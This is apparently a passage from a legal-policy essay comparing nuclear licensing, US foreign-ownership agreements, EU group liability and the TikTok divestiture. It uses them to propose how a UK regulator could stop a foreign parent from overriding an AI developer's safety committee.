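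The parent gives up much of its freedom to run the site from head office, even though it does not sign the licence. Standard licence condition 36 requires the licensee to maintain adequate money and staff, and to assess any reorganisation that might affect safety. The ONR can direct the licensee to halt such a reorganisation and, under condition 31, to shut down a plant or process. Breaking a licence condition is a criminal offence, and the ONR can also revoke the licence.

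Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, shows how this works with foreign owners. The French state-owned company EDF and the Chinese state-owned company CGN own the English licensee. The ONR can stop work on the site without having power over the owners in France and China. But the owners still choose most of the licensee's directors and decide how much to invest, which limits the licensee's independence. In 2016 the British government also announced that it would take a special share in future nuclear power projects, to prevent owners from selling significant stakes without its consent.

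Condition 36 is particularly worth copying. A similar rule for AI developers would require S to assess the effect on safety before P moved the committee's staff or computing power to other work, whatever P's reason. The regulator could stop the change while it checked the assessment.

The nuclear approach would work for AI only if the subsidiary also controlled where the weights were, because the parent could move a copy of them abroad overnight, which nobody can do with a reactor.

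### Foreign owners of American defence contractors

The United States asks foreign owners to give up more. Under 32 CFR 117.11, part of the rules on classified contracts, an American company under foreign ownership, control or influence cannot get or keep a security clearance unless it has dealt with the risk. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign owner has. If the owner has shares but no right to a board seat, a resolution by the American company's board may be enough. An owner with a board seat but no effective control signs a security control agreement.

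An owner with effective control usually needs one of three stronger arrangements. The least drastic is a special security agreement between the foreign parent, the American company and the US government. The parent keeps representatives on the board, but government-approved outside directors, all American citizens, must outnumber them. Under the government's standard agreement, the parent normally cannot finish removing an outside director until the government has approved a successor. BAE Systems, a British company, has long had an American subsidiary operating under such an agreement, so a foreign parent can own a large and successful business on these terms.

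Under a proxy agreement, the parent hands its votes to at least three American citizens with security clearances, again subject to government approval. A voting trust is similar, but the parent also transfers legal title to its shares. The proxy holders or trustees run the company independently of the parent, which becomes little more than a financial beneficiary.

The parent may still keep a right to approve a few decisions, such as a merger, the sale of the business or a bankruptcy filing. This reverses the roles in S, because outsiders have the general power to run the company and the parent has only a short list of reserved matters. The arrangement would protect S's committee well, but P would have paid for a developer that it could not manage.

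A committee of directors and executives with security clearances supervises security, and the company reports on its compliance every year. If the parent breaks the agreement, the government can withdraw the company's clearance, which ends its access to classified work. The government can do this without finding the parent's assets or persuading a foreign court.

Foreign parents accept these terms because American defence contracts are valuable. Safety regulators seldom buy a developer's products, so an AI regulator would need to offer something else P wants, such as permission to operate S or sell its models in the country.

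### Laws that make the group answer

Under Schedule 15 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can hold a parent company jointly liable for its subsidiary's failure to comply, even if the parent has not signed anything. Ofcom must first give the parent a chance to respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and the percentage applies to the whole group's revenue when group companies are jointly liable. The Act mostly covers search engines, pornography sites and services on which users share content, and does not generally govern the training or release of AI models.

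Ofcom can struggle to collect fines abroad. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, said through its lawyers that it would not pay. The Act provides a better tool for such cases by letting a British court order payment companies, advertisers, app stores or internet providers to stop supporting a service, even if its owner ignores Ofcom.

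EU competition law can hold a parent liable for its subsidiary's conduct when both belong to the same undertaking, a single economic unit that may contain several companies. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the Court of Justice upheld a fine of about €21 million that the European Commission had imposed jointly on a Dutch parent and its subsidiaries that took part in a cartel for an animal feed additive. If a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, the Commission may presume that the parent has decisive influence over it unless the parent proves that the subsidiary acts independently on the market.

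Under an AI statute with the same presumption, a regulator would not need to find an email in which P ordered the release. P might point to S's safety committee as proof that S was independent. That argument would probably fail under *Akzo*, because the court considers all the economic, organisational and legal links between the companies, and the committee's veto over six decisions leaves P in charge of the rest. A fair AI law should still treat a parent that respected the committee's refusal differently from one that overrode it.

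Conversely, the Court of Justice held in *Sumal v Mercedes Benz Trucks España* (2021) that a victim can sue a subsidiary for its parent's infringement if the two form one economic unit and the subsidiary's business is connected with the infringement. Sumal, a Spanish company, had bought two lorries and claimed about €22,000 from Mercedes' Spanish subsidiary for the effects of a cartel in which the German parent had taken part. A similar rule for AI would let victims sue S at home for harm caused by a model that P released from abroad. P would lose the assets it kept in S, but not necessarily anything else.

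An announcement of a fine, like the list of signatories to the EU's AI code, may not show which company in a group is bound. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Its announcement named the recipient as "X", which is also the name of the platform. An Irish subsidiary, X Internet Unlimited Company, provides the service in the EU. Under EU law, a decision addressed to particular persons binds only them, so the American owners would have to pay the fine themselves only if the decision also named them. The decision's list of addressees shows who is bound, and an AI regulator should publish that list with its announcement.

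### TikTok: the agreement that the government rejected

ByteDance, the Chinese group that owns TikTok, offered the US government more extensive safeguards than most regulators get from a parent company. The government worried that China could make ByteDance hand over Americans' data or secretly change which videos Americans saw. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and the two sides began to negotiate a national security agreement instead.

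By August 2022, ByteDance and the U.S. government had a draft agreement of about 90 pages. TikTok would have put its American data and related operations into a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, whose directors would have needed the government's approval. Oracle, an American technology company, would have stored the data and inspected the source code, and independent monitors and auditors would have checked compliance. The government could have shut TikTok down in the United States for certain breaches. ByteDance says it spent more than $2 billion implementing much of this without waiting for the agreement to be signed.

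The government decided that this was not enough while ByteDance remained in control. Some American data could still have gone to China, and ByteDance's executives could still have directed parts of the American business. Engineers in China would have kept developing the recommendation algorithm. The source code had about two billion lines, and the government understood from Oracle that a review would take three years, during which the code would keep changing. Officials concluded that they could not reliably detect a breach and did not trust ByteDance to report one.

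TikTok replied that the government had stopped negotiating seriously without explaining what was wrong with the draft. It said the government had no public evidence that China had manipulated TikTok's content in the United States, and under the draft could have shut the service down if anything went wrong. TikTok also argued that it could not separate the American service from the global one in the time allowed, and that China would not permit the export of the algorithm. These arguments have weight, and the shutdown power was a stronger sanction than Ofwat has over an ultimate controller. But the government could use that power only if it discovered a breach, which officials doubted they could do.

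In April 2024, Congress passed a law barring American app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting TikTok unless ByteDance sold it by 19 January 2025. Companies that broke the law faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. The law would work even if American courts could not reach ByteDance, because they could reach Apple, Google and Oracle.

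On 6 December 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law. The judges considered the draft agreement as a less restrictive alternative but deferred to the government's view that it was inadequate. The US Supreme Court also upheld the law, unanimously, on 17 January 2025. It relied on the risk to Americans' data and held that the government did not have to choose the least restrictive option available. Neither court found that the agreement would have failed, but both held that the government could refuse to take that risk.

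TikTok went offline in the United States for several hours on the weekend of the deadline. On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he repeatedly extended the delay. Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their American app stores until mid-February, and restored it only after the government had assured them they would not be punished.

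A joint venture took over TikTok's American data security, algorithm security and content moderation on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the app could still count as foreign-controlled under the statute. Other investors, many of them connected with existing ByteDance shareholders, hold the rest. Most of the venture's seven directors are American. ByteDance's own companies still run advertising and online shopping.

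The joint venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data, but it licenses the algorithm from ByteDance. Some members of Congress asked whether this arrangement complied with the statute, which forbids the two sides from cooperating on the algorithm after a sale. Trump had already determined in September 2025 that the plan qualified. ByteDance gave up control of the parts that worried the government most but kept the technology and much of the business.

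An agreement with a parent such as P is worth little if the parent builds the product and nobody else can check what the product does. Inspecting an AI model is arguably harder than inspecting two billion lines of code, because engineers can read code but cannot yet reliably identify a model's dangerous abilities from its weights. The threat of exclusion from a large market moved ByteDance after years of negotiation had failed, but enforcement depended on politics even after the Supreme Court had ruled. A regulator that tried to switch off a popular AI model could expect similar political pressure.

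Exclusion is also less effective against an AI developer than against TikTok. TikTok needs app stores and servers to reach its users every day, but people can run published model weights without either. A dangerous model can also cause harm from P's own laboratory before it has any customers. Britain is a much smaller market than the United States, so P might prefer to leave.

### What a regulator could require of S and P

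The UK does not license AI developers, so Parliament would have to create the licence first. The nearest existing power is in the National Security and Investment Act 2021. A buyer must notify the government before acquiring a large enough stake in a company in certain sectors, including artificial intelligence, and the government can block the deal or attach conditions. The government could therefore make a foreign buyer promise to respect S's committee. But it can do so only on national security grounds, and generally only when someone acquires control or influence. If P bought S years ago, it is probably too late to use this power.

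A licence condition for S could borrow from each of the sectors above:

> S may train or release a frontier model only while:
> (a) P has promised S, H and the regulator by deed not to override the Safety Committee, and to prevent its affiliates from doing so;
> (b) a UK company that the regulator can direct holds all of P's shares in S;
> (c) most of S's directors are independent of P, and P does not remove any of them until the regulator has approved a successor;
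> (d) S keeps the weights in the UK under split keys; and
> (e) a UK bank guarantees payment of £100 million to the regulator if anyone in P's group releases a model that the Committee has refused.

Paragraph (a) of the undertaking lets the regulator sue P without directing S to do so, which corrects the main fault in the water licences. The promise to H is still useful because foreign courts are generally more willing to enforce a private contract than another country's regulatory penalties. The undertaking legally binds P, but it may not constrain P in practice before day 14.

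If P used section 168 of the Companies Act to dismiss the independent directors anyway, the dismissal would be valid, but S would lose its permission to release the model, so the new board could not lawfully release it on day 14. Parliament could also disapply section 168 for these directors, which would be simpler. The orders would bind P-UK, the company that votes on S's directors.

**Local custody.** Custody restrains P even if P signs nothing, because P physically cannot release a model it does not have. This is the strongest protection in the list for an existing model, but it does not cover a model that P trains abroad. S would also depend on the security of a few British data centres, so it should keep an encrypted backup at a second site.

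In the earlier example, P saved £30 million by overriding the committee. If doing so had also meant certain loss of a £100 million bond, P would have been £70 million worse off. Even a 50% chance of losing the bond would outweigh the saving, because the expected loss would be £50 million. If a bank guaranteed the bond for 1% a year, P would pay £1 million annually, and the regulator could collect from the bank without pursuing P abroad. But if an early release were worth £500 million, P might accept losing the bond. Parliament should set the amount in legislation, because English courts can refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

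**Exclusion from the market.** If P released the model anyway, a court could order British app stores, hosting companies and payment providers to stop supporting it. Suppose P earned £1 billion a year in Britain. Losing that revenue would matter far more to P than losing the bond. But excluding the whole group would also harm customers who rely on unrelated products, so the regulator should start with the refused model and extend the exclusion to other products only if P still did not comply.

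| Tool | Whom does it bind in law? | Does it restrain P in practice? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | S | Only if P wants S to keep operating | P can close S |
| Undertaking to H and the regulator | P | If P has assets or a cooperative court within reach | Enforcement may come too late |
| Order to the UK holding company | P-UK | Yes, for votes on S's shares | No power over P's other companies |
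| Independent directors | S; P-UK if the regulator directs it | Yes, while P needs the licence | Staff may follow P instead |
| Local custody of weights | S and the key holders | Yes, for models that S holds | Models trained elsewhere |
| Bond | The bank, which must pay | It raises the price of an override | P may be willing to pay |
| Exclusion from the market | S and local service providers | If the market is large enough | Published weights |

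P's best response to these measures together would be to move its AI development to a country with weaker requirements. The British regulator could not stop P from hiring researchers and training a new model there, but it could stop S from sending the existing weights abroad. P would then have to spend time and money training a replacement. This gives the regulator some leverage, though less as P's other laboratories catch up with S.
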